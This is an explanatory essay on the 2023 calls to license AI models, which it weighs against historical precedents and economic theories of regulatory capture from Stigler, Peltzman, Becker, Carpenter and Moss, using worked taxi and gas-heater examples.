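# Industries that asked to be licensed: radio, aviation, meatpacking and the professions as precedents for AI licensing

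## The 2023 calls for AI licensing and the terms of the dispute

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told a US Senate subcommittee that the federal government should consider licensing the most powerful AI models. Critics answered that established firms have often asked governments for licensing, or something close to it, to keep competitors out. They usually cite radio stations, airlines, meatpackers and doctors. How much those examples prove about AI depends on what happened in each industry and how closely AI licensing would resemble the rules those industries obtained.

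The official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains several versions of the proposal. In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, he proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by outside experts. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and Altman agreed that AI tools should need one too. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was looser, calling for "licensing or registration requirements". A company that only registers makes itself known to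 the government without needing its approval.

Altman meant licensing for future systems. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, and told Senator Jon Ossoff that Congress could set the threshold by the computing power that goes into a model or, preferably, by what the model can do, such as helping to create novel biological agents. Startups, open-source projects and individual researchers below the threshold would face lighter rules. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, took the same position. Efforts above the threshold would eventually answer to an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while smaller models would stay free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

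Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, favoured licensing but warned of rules so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Altman also warned of a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting injured people sue instead.

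Outside the hearing, critics made the charge more bluntly. "Regulation invariably favours incumbents and can stifle innovation," Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, told The Verge. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay, was subtitled "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents". A writer on the economics site Econlib argued that OpenAI could protect its profits either by constant innovation, which is expensive, or by having the government reduce the number of firms entering the market. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, worried instead that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" after which companies carried on as before. Mostaque's objection applies to licences so hard to get that they shut out rivals, while West's applies to licences so easy to get that they restrain nobody,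 and fixing one problem may worsen the other.

Both sides had commercial interests. Mostaque ran a smaller competitor to OpenAI. Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer of IBM, a much older company than OpenAI, told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed and that "some" AI tools might "potentially" require a licence. So only part of the AI industry asked for licensing in 2023.

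Altman's exemption for small developers meets only part of the criticism. A startup competing with OpenAI's best model would have to cross the threshold, so it would need a licence just as it became a serious rival. But Altman told Senator Cory Booker that very few companies could train the most capable models anyway, because of the resources required. If that is true, a licence would exclude few firms that could otherwise enter.

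Altman has since changed position. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he and three other technology executives urged a hands-off approach, which Tech Policy Press called "a notable shift in posture". Fortune (2025) also recalled his earlier request for a licensing agency. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 he was asking lawmakers to pay for more government testing of models and to reject any requirement of approval before release. An executive order that month set up a nominally voluntary review of up to 30 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI then restricted a new model to customers the administration had approved, and that Anthropic had taken two models offline to comply with a government directive. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term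 default". By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's still unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system.

The reversal counts against the simplest version of the critics' story, in which OpenAI wanted a licence as a lasting commercial advantage, but does not refute it. A company may want licensing when it expects to help design the system, and resist it when an administration could use it to block the company itself. What Altman privately wanted in 2023 probably can't be known, and it is more useful to ask what licences do once they exist.

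### What a licence does to a market

A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. The authority that grants it can usually refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. An incumbent is a firm or practitioner already in the market when a rule is made. A barrier to entry is anything that keeps newcomers out of the market or makes it expensive to enter. Examples include a legal limit on the number of competitors and the cost of a large computing cluster, which is a barrier even without government action.

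Suppose a town has ten taxis. Each makes 100 trips a week, and a fare of $8 covers the fuel, the car and a wage equal to what the driver could earn in other work. The town grows until people want 1,500 trips a week at $8 instead of 1,000. If anyone may drive a taxi, five more drivers start work and the fare settles at $8 again.

Now suppose the council requires a licence and issues only ten. The taxis can still supply only 1,000 trips a week, so the fare rises until people want only that many, say at $12. Each driver takes in $1,200 a week instead of $800 for the same work. Economists call the extra $400 a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay. Together, the ten drivers collect $4,000 a week in rent from their passengers. Passengers also forgo 500 trips a week that they would have bought at $8, and five people who would have driven taxis do something else.

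If drivers can sell their licences, a newcomer will pay a large sum up front for the right to an extra $400 a week. The retiring driver leaves with the money, and the newcomer, after deducting the price of the licence, earns only an ordinary living. Reopening the market would then ruin someone who never profited from closing it, which is one reason such schemes are hard to undo even when everybody can see what they cost.

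The arithmetic is the same whatever the council's reason for setting the limit. The council may have been worried about traffic. The drivers may have lobbied for the limit, or they may have opposed it and later found that it benefited them. Regulatory capture is a narrower idea than rent. It means that an industry, through its own deliberate action, has turned regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Ten drivers each collecting $400 a week in rent give reason to suspect capture, but proving it requires evidence of what the drivers did.

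Permission to trade comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. An authority can refuse an entry licence because it judges that the market already has enough suppliers. Safety certification goes to any applicant who meets a technical or competence standard, however many there are.

Suppose the taxi town's council drops the limit of ten and instead admits any driver who passes a yearly inspection costing $5,200, which is $100 a week or $1 a trip. New drivers will enter as long as the fare is above $9, so it settles at about $9 instead of $12. If the original ten drivers also pay for the inspection, they earn no rent. They earn a rent of $1 a trip only if the council excuses them. Whether certification favours incumbents therefore depends on who must take the test, what it costs, and whether that cost weighs more on small firms than on large ones.

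### Three questions for each precedent

People arguing about AI licensing tend to move quickly from "the industry asked for it" to "the industry benefited" and then to "the public would have been better off without it". These claims need separate evidence, so each historical case raises three questions: who asked for the rules, who gained from them, and what would probably have happened without them.

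Finding out who asked for licensing depends mostly on documents and dates. A trade association that drafts a bill plays a different role from one that endorses it when it is almost certain to pass. Firms also ask for one version of a rule while fighting another. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, said that industries come to Congress in favour of rules, "but not those rules".

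Incumbents' gains from a rule show up in prices, profits, market shares and the number of new firms, while the public's show up in accidents, deaths or whatever harm the rule was meant to reduce. The same rule can benefit both groups, but the critics have in mind rules that benefit only incumbents.

The hardest of the three is what would have happened without licensing. There would usually still be some restraint, since courts, insurers, large customers and other agencies may act if the legislature does not. Hawley's proposal to let injured people sue AI companies was one such alternative. A licensing scheme should be judged against its most likely substitute. Identifying that substitute takes some guesswork, and historians and economists often disagree about a case because they have guessed differently.

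An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Poisoning from gas heaters kills forty people a year in some country. The three largest manufacturers ask for a law requiring every design to pass a laboratory test. Ten small workshops, which make many designs in small batches, oppose it. The legislature passes the law. Five years later, eight of the workshops have closed, the three large firms sell more heaters at higher prices, and deaths have fallen to ten a year.

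The manufacturers asked for the law, quite possibly to get rid of the workshops, and they gained from it. The law also saved thirty lives a year. All of these figures could have been the same if a consumers' league had demanded the law over the manufacturers' objections.

Suppose also that, before the law passed, the big shops had already decided to stop selling untested heaters after a run of lawsuits. If that decision alone would have closed six of the eight workshops and brought deaths down to fifteen a year, the law accounts for two closures and five lives saved a year. Its opponents and supporters both overstate its effect because they overlook the shops' decision.

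It still matters who asked for a law, because those who ask often help to write it. In the taxi town, the wording of the law determined whether the original ten drivers earned a rent. A request from incumbents is a good reason to read the exemptions closely, but it does not show who gained.

### Why critics turn to history

Both sides at the 2023 hearing argued from precedent. Graham and Senator Peter Welch cited the licensing of nuclear plants, and Welch added the commissions Congress had created for the railroads and Wall Street. Marcus wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration, with developers required to make a safety case before getting a licence. Hawley said that regulatory capture had "been our history for 100 years". Blumenthal, who was open to a new agency, thought one could name five failures of regulation for every success, and mentioned airlines as one industry where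 consolidation had reduced competition.

The older cases help critics of licensing in two ways. They answer Durbin, because broadcasters asked for federal regulation in the 1920s and airlines did in the 1930s. They also let critics argue from results, because the older schemes ran for decades, while AI licensing does not yet have a record of prices or refused applicants. In 1971 the economist George Stigler published a general theory that covers such cases, arguing that industries as a rule acquire regulation because it benefits them. If Stigler was right, anyone who claims that AI would be different bears the burden of proof.

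The cases differ in the kind of permission required and the problem the rules were supposed to solve. In the 1920s, American radio stations were interfering with one another's signals, so somebody had to decide who could use which frequency. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes in the United States from the late 1930s, comes closest to the taxi town with its ten licences. An airline that wanted a new route had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required it, meaning that the public needed another supplier. The certification of aircraft, pilots and medicines is closer to what Graham and Marcus had in mind. Federal meat inspection, which began in the early 1890s and which Congress broadened and tightened in 1906, did not limit the number of packers, and the dispute is over whether large firms wanted it because it would cost their small rivals more. The licensing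 of doctors, midwives and other occupations offers the best chance of learning what would have happened without the rules, because American states adopted them at different times and economists can compare states that had a rule with states that did not.

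## Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation

For most of the twentieth century, economists assumed that governments regulate industries to correct market failures, such as monopoly prices or dangers that customers cannot see, a view known as the public-interest theory of regulation. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, came to doubt it partly because he and Claire Friedland looked for evidence that regulation had lowered electricity prices for consumers and found none. He then asked why a policy that failed at its purpose existed and why it lasted, as Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues recount in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of anniversary essays.

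In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He acknowledged that some regulation is "thrust upon" an industry, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he thought such burdens were exceptional and that the same theory could explain them.

### What an industry can get from the state

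Stigler began with "the power to coerce", the one resource that a state has and private citizens lack. A state can take money through taxes and forbid people to trade. An industry that can direct this power has four main uses for it.

The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from government is a subsidy. American domestic airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, and an airline did not need to carry mail to get them.

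An industry may also want to control the entry of new rivals. Existing firms can discourage newcomers on their own, for instance by keeping prices low, but Stigler thought that requiring newcomers to get legal permission worked far better. The Civil Aeronautics Board had admitted no new major airline since 1938. A new bank effectively needed insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation before it could open, and the agency had used its control over that insurance to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 per cent.

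Sam Peltzman, then Stigler's doctoral student, had studied the same rule and found a substantial effect. Stigler still believed that regulation mostly had no effect, and at first he sent Peltzman away for six months to find "the right answer", according to an essay by Peltzman that the blog Conversable Economist quotes. The evidence on banks helped persuade Stigler that regulation has large effects, which benefit the industry.

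Industries also want the state to act on other industries' products. Butter producers would like it to suppress margarine, a substitute, and encourage bread, a complement. Airlines supported federal subsidies for airports, and building unions used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials.

Finally, an industry may want the state to fix prices even after the state has limited entry. In the taxi town, if each of the ten licences let its holder run any number of taxis, the holders would add cars until the fare fell back to $8, so they would also need a legal minimum fare. Stigler made this point about trucking, where a firm with one licence could put more trucks on the road.

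### Why a licence is worth more than cash

Stigler's most original argument starts from the question of why the powerful oil industry did not simply ask the government for money. Instead, the United States limited imports of foreign oil and gave refiners quotas that entitled them to buy some of it. He estimated that this cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

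The official reason for the quotas was national defence, since the country would need its own oil in a war. Stigler replied that a tariff would have protected domestic oil just as well and left the profits with the Treasury. He explained the quotas by arguing that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner.

In the taxi town, limiting licences to ten kept the fare at $12 and gave each driver $400 a week above an ordinary living, at no cost to the council. Suppose the council instead leaves the market open and pays every taxi driver $400 a week out of taxes. At a fare of $8, a driver would make $1,200 a week for work that normally pays $800, so more people start driving, and the fare has to fall to fill the extra taxis. At $4, say, people want 2,000 trips a week, which keeps twenty taxis busy. Each driver then takes $400 in fares and $400 from the council,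 and is back to $800. Taxpayers are spending $8,000 a week and passengers are getting cheap rides, but the original ten drivers have no lasting gain.

A cash subsidy serves an industry well only if new firms cannot easily enter. Stigler noted that the owners of domestic oil wells, unlike the refiners, would have found a cash payment or a tariff as attractive as the import quota. Refiners would have had to share the gains with anyone who had the capital to build a refinery, whereas the supply of oil-bearing land was fixed.

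From this he hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. He also expected regulators to slow the growth of new firms. For example, a new savings and loan company could not offer depositors a higher rate than the one prevailing in its community.

### How ten drivers outvote a town

Passengers outnumber taxi drivers, and Stigler thought voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote. To explain why democracies adopt such schemes anyway, he compared voting with shopping. A traveller chooses between the train and the plane for each trip, and people who never travel have no say. In politics everybody decides together, every few years, on hundreds of questions at once, and most voters have little to gain from studying any one of them.

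The quotas cost $5 billion a year, or about $25 per American. Few people would learn the details of import policy for $25, and fewer would change their vote over it. But a refiner with millions of dollars at stake could afford to employ people to work on it full time.

The refiners could also offer politicians something in return. A political party needs votes and resources both during and between elections, and an industry can supply campaign contributions, fund-raisers and jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that so many politicians were lawyers because an industry can send business to a congressman's law firm, but would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. A representative who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-financed campaigns for a more obliging successor, while most of the voters who benefited from the refusals would not notice.

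Organising also has costs. A law that helps all refiners also helps those that gave nothing to the campaign for it, so each would prefer the others to pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Stigler's treatment of it owed much to Mancur Olson's 1960s work on collective action. Stigler supposed that an industry with a few big firms would solve it more easily than one with thousands of small ones. He called this a plausible conjecture, because economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave.

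Stigler thought that industries did not get everything they wanted from regulation. He gave three reasons why a private cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices up, could serve its members better than regulation if it held together.

Politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Regulatory procedure is also slow and expensive. One study that Stigler cited found that natural gas sold across state lines, which needed federal review, cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state. Legislators also give outsiders influence over the industry. Television companies would have earned more if the government had not spread channels among so many small communities, and railroads had to fight local opposition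 before closing lines that lost money.

The quota figures complicate the usual argument against AI licensing, that it would favour the largest companies. In Stigler's account, small incumbents do rather well out of regulation, while consumers and firms that do not exist yet lose out.

### Trucks and barbers

Stigler offered two statistical tests. Both are regressions, which estimate how far one quantity moves with another when the remaining factors stay the same.

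Stigler's trucking test used the weight limits that every state had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking freight from the railroads, mainly on short hauls, so he expected railroads to press for low limits in states where their own hauls were short, and farmers who owned trucks to press for high limits. He also expected states with better roads to allow heavier trucks, because the public would worry less about damage. His estimates imply the following differences between states.

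| Difference between states | Four-wheel trucks | Six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers | limit 3,360 lb higher | limit 4,370 lb higher |
| Average rail haul 100 miles longer | limit 2,870 lb higher | limit 7,880 lb higher |
| 10 percentage points more high-quality road | limit 2,640 lb higher | limit 2,530 lb higher |

Together, the three factors account for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. Stigler wrote that all three were statistically significant, but the estimate for road quality is too imprecise to rule out chance for six-wheel trucks.

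The pattern fits Stigler's theory, but legislatures that cared only about safety might have set much the same limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. Better evidence of the railroads' influence is a rule in Texas and Louisiana, which Stigler mentions in passing and which is hard to justify on safety grounds. It allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

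The railroads and the farmers fought over these limits, and the truckers had to live with the result. Stigler's better test is therefore of regulation that one industry obtains against another, and it does not show an industry seeking rules for itself.

Stigler tested his theory on occupational licensing by recording the year each state first regulated entry to eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians. He reasoned that if practitioners obtained licensing through political strength, it should have come earlier where the occupation made up a larger share of the workforce and where more of its members lived in large cities, since people who live close together are easier to organise. A state with 10 percentage points more of its physicians in cities started licensing them about two and a half years earlier.

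Physicians were among the better fits for the theory. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction Stigler expected. The two factors explained a third of the variation for veterinarians and less than 1 per cent for embalmers. When he pooled the occupations, he found a clear effect for cities and none for size. Stigler wrote that the results "are not robust" and suggested that crude data might be the reason. For instance, he used 1930 figures for the barbers in each state, although fourteen states were licensing barbers by 1910.

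He also compared licensed and unlicensed professions in 1960. Members of licensed professions earned more, $8,741 a year on average against $5,768, and were much less likely to work for an employer. Stigler thought employers mattered because a business that hires many draftsmen has a reason to fight a law that makes draftsmen scarce, while a dentist's patients are unlikely to organise. States with a lot of livestock were later to license veterinarians, who do have a well-defined set of customers. But the gap in earnings proves little, because licensing might have caused it. Stigler dealt with this by assuming that the licensed professions had also earned more before they were licensed.

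This pattern can also be explained by the public interest. Patients and clients often cannot judge a practitioner's skill, and Carrigan and Coglianese observe that licensing would do the most good in cities and in large occupations, where Stigler found or expected the earliest licensing. He claimed only "a modicum" of additional support from the comparison of professions, which seems about right. Economists have since collected much better evidence on occupational licensing, and it is a stronger basis for relying on Stigler's theory today than his 1971 regressions.

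### Peltzman's politician

Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) put the argument into mathematical form and changed its conclusion. In Stigler's version, groups bid for the state's favour and one of them wins. Peltzman, by then also a Chicago economist, asked what a politician who wanted as much support as possible would do.

In his model the politician's majority, M, depends on the price consumers pay, p, and the profits producers earn, π:

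M = M(p, π)

A higher price loses votes, and higher profits bring support. The politician cannot choose the two separately, because profits depend on the price and on costs, c, through a profit function, π = f(p, c). The majority is largest where

−M_p / f_p = M_π

Here M_p is the change in support when the price rises slightly, f_p is the extra profit from that rise, and M_π is the support that one more dollar of profit brings. So the politician raises the price until the votes gained from another dollar of profit equal the votes lost by raising the price enough to produce it.

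A cartel would choose the price that maximizes its profits. Near that price, a small change hardly affects profits, but consumers still notice it. A politician who has set the price that high can therefore win back votes by lowering it a little, at almost no cost to producers. So as long as higher prices lose any votes, the politician will set the price below the one the industry would like best.

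In the taxi town, the council sets the fare indirectly by deciding how many taxis to allow. Suppose each extra dollar on the fare reduces the number of trips by 125 a week.

| Fare | Trips a week | Drivers' total rent a week |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 1,500 | $0 |
| $10 | 1,250 | $2,500 |
| $12 | 1,000 | $4,000 |
| $14 | 750 | $4,500 |
| $16 | 500 | $4,000 |

The drivers want a fare of $14. Raising the fare from $8 to $12 gives them $4,000 a week and costs passengers $5,000: an extra $4 on each of 1,000 trips, plus about $1,000 for the trips they give up. Raising it from $12 to $14 gives the drivers only $500 more and costs passengers another $1,750. If the council valued a dollar to either side equally, it would choose $8. If the drivers are well organised and the council values a dollar to them twice as much as a dollar to passengers, it would choose $12. It would choose $14 only if it gave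 no weight to the passengers' anger.

Peltzman concluded that even a group that wins all the benefits of regulation will get less than it could have got from a private cartel. A politician may also do better by splitting the groups, giving some consumers a subsidised price and making some producers pay. Stigler had treated favours to outsiders as a nuisance that industries put up with, but in Peltzman's model they are part of how regulation works.

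In Peltzman's model, a politician gains most by moving a price a long way, so the best targets for regulation are very competitive industries, whose producers would be grateful for a higher price, and monopolies, whose customers would be grateful for a lower one. An industry with a few firms and a price in between offers less. Peltzman also expected regulation to favour producers in depressions and consumers in good times, and noted that it had often arrived in industries that were growing fast, such as trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s. He presented these patterns as suggestive and in need of testing, and admitted that the model did not explain why governments had been so slow to regulate many competitive shops and factories.

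Peltzman even found a qualification in the electricity study that had begun Stigler's work on regulation. Stigler and Friedland's own figures showed that regulation had no effect on prices in 1912 but had reduced them by about 10 per cent by 1937, as he would expect in an industry whose costs were falling.

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, names a 1983 article by Gary Becker as the other major development of the theory. Becker, also at Chicago, had groups compete by putting pressure on the government, each pushing harder when it had more to gain or lose. The key factor in his version is waste. The $12 fare costs passengers $5,000 a week and gives drivers $4,000, so $1,000 is lost. The more a policy wastes, the harder its victims will fight relative to what its winners can collect. Policies that correct a real market failure have an advantage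 because they create gains instead of destroying them, so even a politician with no interest in the public good might adopt them.

### The laws that industry fought

When Stigler's article appeared, American governments were expanding a kind of regulation he had hardly discussed. The new rules covered pollution, workplace safety, pensions and consumer products, and they applied across many industries at once. Peltzman writes, in the essay that Conversable Economist quotes, that those industries "invariably resisted" them.

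This is hard to reconcile with the theory, and not only with the words "as a rule". Clean air is worth a modest amount to each of millions of people, most of whom do not know one another. The cost of cleaning up falls on a limited number of companies, which know exactly how much they stand to lose. If small organised groups beat large scattered ones, the companies should have won. Stigler wrote in 1975 that his theory would fail if a group with more at stake and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less at stake and higher costs. The pollution laws look very much like such a case.

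Several contributors to Lancieri and colleagues dispute Stigler's theory. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, calls its central claim false, "even a kind of fairy tale". One of his examples is the 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars, which carmakers strenuously opposed and the government expected to cost more than $600 million a year. He would accept the claim if Stigler had limited it to "some important cases". Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, adds that established drug companies fought the American medicines laws of 1938 and 1962, although they stood to benefit because the laws made it harder for newcomers to compete.

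Sunstein's list is not quite a fair sample, because Stigler was writing mainly about control of prices and entry, and the cameras have little to do with either. But the critics who now apply Stigler's theory to AI safety rules also stretch it beyond those subjects, so Sunstein's objection applies to them even if it only partly applies to Stigler.

Richard Epstein, a legal scholar, suggests in the same collection that the outcome depends on publicity. When an issue is notorious, popular pressure overwhelms the industry and a large new law passes. Later, when voters have moved on, the industry wins small changes that few people hear about. This preserves part of Stigler's theory, in which voters were powerless only because they were not paying attention.

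The theory also did not explain repeal well. In the late 1970s and early 1980s Congress removed much of the control over prices and entry in airlines and trucking, which, according to the theory, incumbents had acquired and should have been able to keep. An earlier attempt had failed. In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman served on a government committee that wanted more competition in trucking and railroads. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, ended the project by calling the committee's members to a meeting and explaining that most congressmen had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts. In 1975, as president, Ford ordered his economic advisers to make the same reform their highest priority, and it became law within five years. The truckers' position had not changed, but by then inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and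 Congress was paying billions of dollars to cover the losses of a bankrupt railroad.

Peltzman, who helped build the theory, now separates two claims that Stigler had joined together. He thinks the claim that industries bring about regulation is often wrong, and that an industry "often—perhaps mainly" resists new regulation. But he thinks Stigler was right that industries influence how regulation works once it exists. The agency needs information that the companies have, and the companies stay involved long after the public has lost interest.

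Incumbents can gain even from rules they opposed. Peltzman gives two examples. A large company can more easily afford to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective than a small one can, and the paperwork required by the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. So a law can harm smaller companies even if the incumbents opposed it.

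### When an industry asks for a licence

Stigler's theory predicts that when an industry requests a licence, the request will come from firms already in the market, and they will want the licence to be hard for newcomers to get. They will lose interest if the legislature offers one to anyone who passes an easy test. Once the law is in force, fewer firms will enter and prices will stay above costs. With Peltzman's amendments, the theory also predicts that legislators will reserve some of the benefit for voters or small firms whose support they need. Altman's 2023 proposal to exempt startups and researchers is consistent with that prediction, but it is equally consistent with a sincere belief that only the largest models are dangerous.

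A licence's value to incumbents depends on who would enter the industry without one. Refiners wanted quotas because others could build refineries. If Altman was right that very few companies can train the most capable models, and if that stays true, those companies are more like the owners of oil wells than the refiners. On Stigler's reasoning, they would then do about as well by asking for money instead. A licence would be worth more to them, and a request for one would deserve more suspicion, as catching up with them became cheaper.

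Stigler's exception matters here too. An industry that expects to be regulated anyway has good reason to ask for the version it dislikes least, and from outside this may look exactly like an industry acquiring regulation. Susan Dudley, another former head of Sunstein's office, gives an example in her essay for Lancieri and colleagues. In 2009 carmakers stood with President Obama on the White House lawn to endorse tighter fuel-economy standards. Dudley explains their support by arguing that a national standard would hold off foreign competitors and a set of differing state rules. If the states were going to act anyway, the carmakers were choosing which regulation to have, and their endorsement is weak evidence that they wanted any.

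## What it takes to show that a regulator was captured

Carmakers may have endorsed fuel-economy standards in 2009 because they wanted regulation, or because they had given up hope of avoiding it. Stigler's rule for settling such questions, written in 1975, was that a policy's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", so whoever gained was presumably meant to gain.

The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation makes somebody richer, so a scholar who looks for winners, and for an organisation that represents them, will almost always find some. In *Capturing History*, Moss and Decker (2014) add that the method becomes circular when scholars use Stigler's theory to infer why a law passed and then count that law as evidence for the theory.

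Established firms can gain even from a regulator who has no wish to help them, because the regulator knows more about them than about newer firms. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who disputed Stigler's account of the drug laws, showed this with a 2004 mathematical model, which he describes in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues.

Imagine a laboratory that approves a gas heater at once if it estimates the chance of danger at below 2 per cent, and otherwise orders six more months of tests. It starts by assuming that 1 design in 20 is dangerous, and gives that assumption as much weight as 20 past designs. A large manufacturer has submitted 200 designs, one of them dangerous, so the laboratory's estimate for its next heater is 2 in 220, or 0.9 per cent. A new workshop has submitted two designs, both safe, so the estimate for its next heater is 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent.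 The manufacturer gets a six-month head start, even though nobody lobbied and the laboratory applied the same formula to everyone.

### Three things to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard than Stigler's. They define capture as a process, or its result, in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and made to serve the firms it governs, because those firms meant this to happen and acted to bring it about. The definition covers the writing of laws as well as their enforcement. Anyone who alleges capture has to do three things:

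- give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for evidence or argument to show it wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry set out to cause the move, and that its efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive is not enough for the last of these, and neither is a benefit.

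In the invented heater case, three manufacturers asked for a testing law, most of their small rivals closed, and deaths fell from forty a year to ten. If the lives saved are worth more than the extra cost of heaters, the law moved policy towards the public interest and was not capture, though many people would call it that. If the manufacturers' lawyers had persuaded the legislature to require a $50,000 test where a $5,000 test would have found the same leaks, that clause could meet the definition of capture even though the rest of the law would not.

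Few cases have evidence this clear. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest in the United States, but even there they call proof of the industry's part "elusive". They accept that their standard will miss some cases of capture because they think false diagnoses are now far more common. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and complains that some of the book's contributors don't meet it. One contributor infers capture from the steady influence of business on transport rules without saying what the public interest required.

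Carpenter has since suggested a more practical benchmark in the online magazine ProMarket. Researchers could treat the statutes Congress passed as the public interest and ask whether an agency has departed from them under pressure from industry. This could work for an agency that fails to enforce a pollution law. It is little help with industry-sought licensing, where the complaint is usually that the firms obtained the statute itself. If a council limits a town to ten taxis at the taxi owners' request, it can enforce that rule faithfully for decades, and this test would not detect capture.

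### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

A captured regulation may still be worth having. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion, put this as an inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its ordinary costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify having it. Capture is strong when

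B − K − C < η

The heater law saves thirty lives a year, so if each life is worth $10 million, B is $300 million. Suppose testing costs $100 million a year and η is zero. The public then gains from the law as long as the needlessly expensive test wastes less than another $200 million a year. If it wastes $50 million, the public still comes out $150 million ahead, so the capture is weak and the sensible remedy is a cheaper test. If it wastes $250 million, the public loses $50 million a year and would be better off without the law.

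The distinction depends on results, not on how much the industry controlled the process. Even if the manufacturers wrote every word of a law, it could still have left the public better off. The distinction also sets a low bar, because it compares the regulation with no regulation rather than with the likely alternative.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare. Their evidence is a small set of mostly American case studies, several of which re-examine agencies already accused of capture. The studies weaken those accusations, but so few cases can't show how common strong capture is.

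Stigler was concerned with capture that builds barriers to entry. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened, or enforced less strictly than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. One of their plausible examples is a series of rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s in which federal bank regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not bind national banks. When they criticized AI licensing in 2023, Mostaque feared barriers to entry and West feared corrosive capture.

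Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture, in which firms weaken regulation, is now probably much more common than capture that creates barriers to entry. So much regulation since the 1970s has dealt with health, safety and the environment, where firms usually want less of it. The two kinds of capture also need different remedies. Repeal removes a barrier to entry, but it would give firms that had weakened a safety rule everything they wanted. After a scandal over the drug Mediator, France replaced its medicines regulator and continued to regulate medicines.

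### What resembles capture

Lobbying does not prove capture, because it can fail. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission created by the act would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. Olney also wrote the letter five years after the commission began, so it is not evidence that the railroads had asked for the commission.

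Regulators also need information that only the industry has. An agency that wants to know how a heater valve fails has to ask the people who make valves. Nolan McCarty, in a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarise, uses a formal model to show that this dependence can make rules favour the industry even when officials are pursuing the public interest. In his model, the result may still be better for the public than a ban or no rules. Wallach objects that the model assumes firms fully understand the harm they may cause. If a company's own engineers don't understand the danger, officials have less to gain by relying on them.

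A regulator may be lenient because voters want it to be. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, in another chapter, found that American mine-safety enforcement changed with the political leadership and with public attention to accidents, which is hard to reconcile with mining companies controlling it. Christopher Carrigan studied the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Some of its staff had taken bribes and excessive gifts, but Carrigan found that the agency's emphasis on producing more oil also reflected what voters and legislators wanted.

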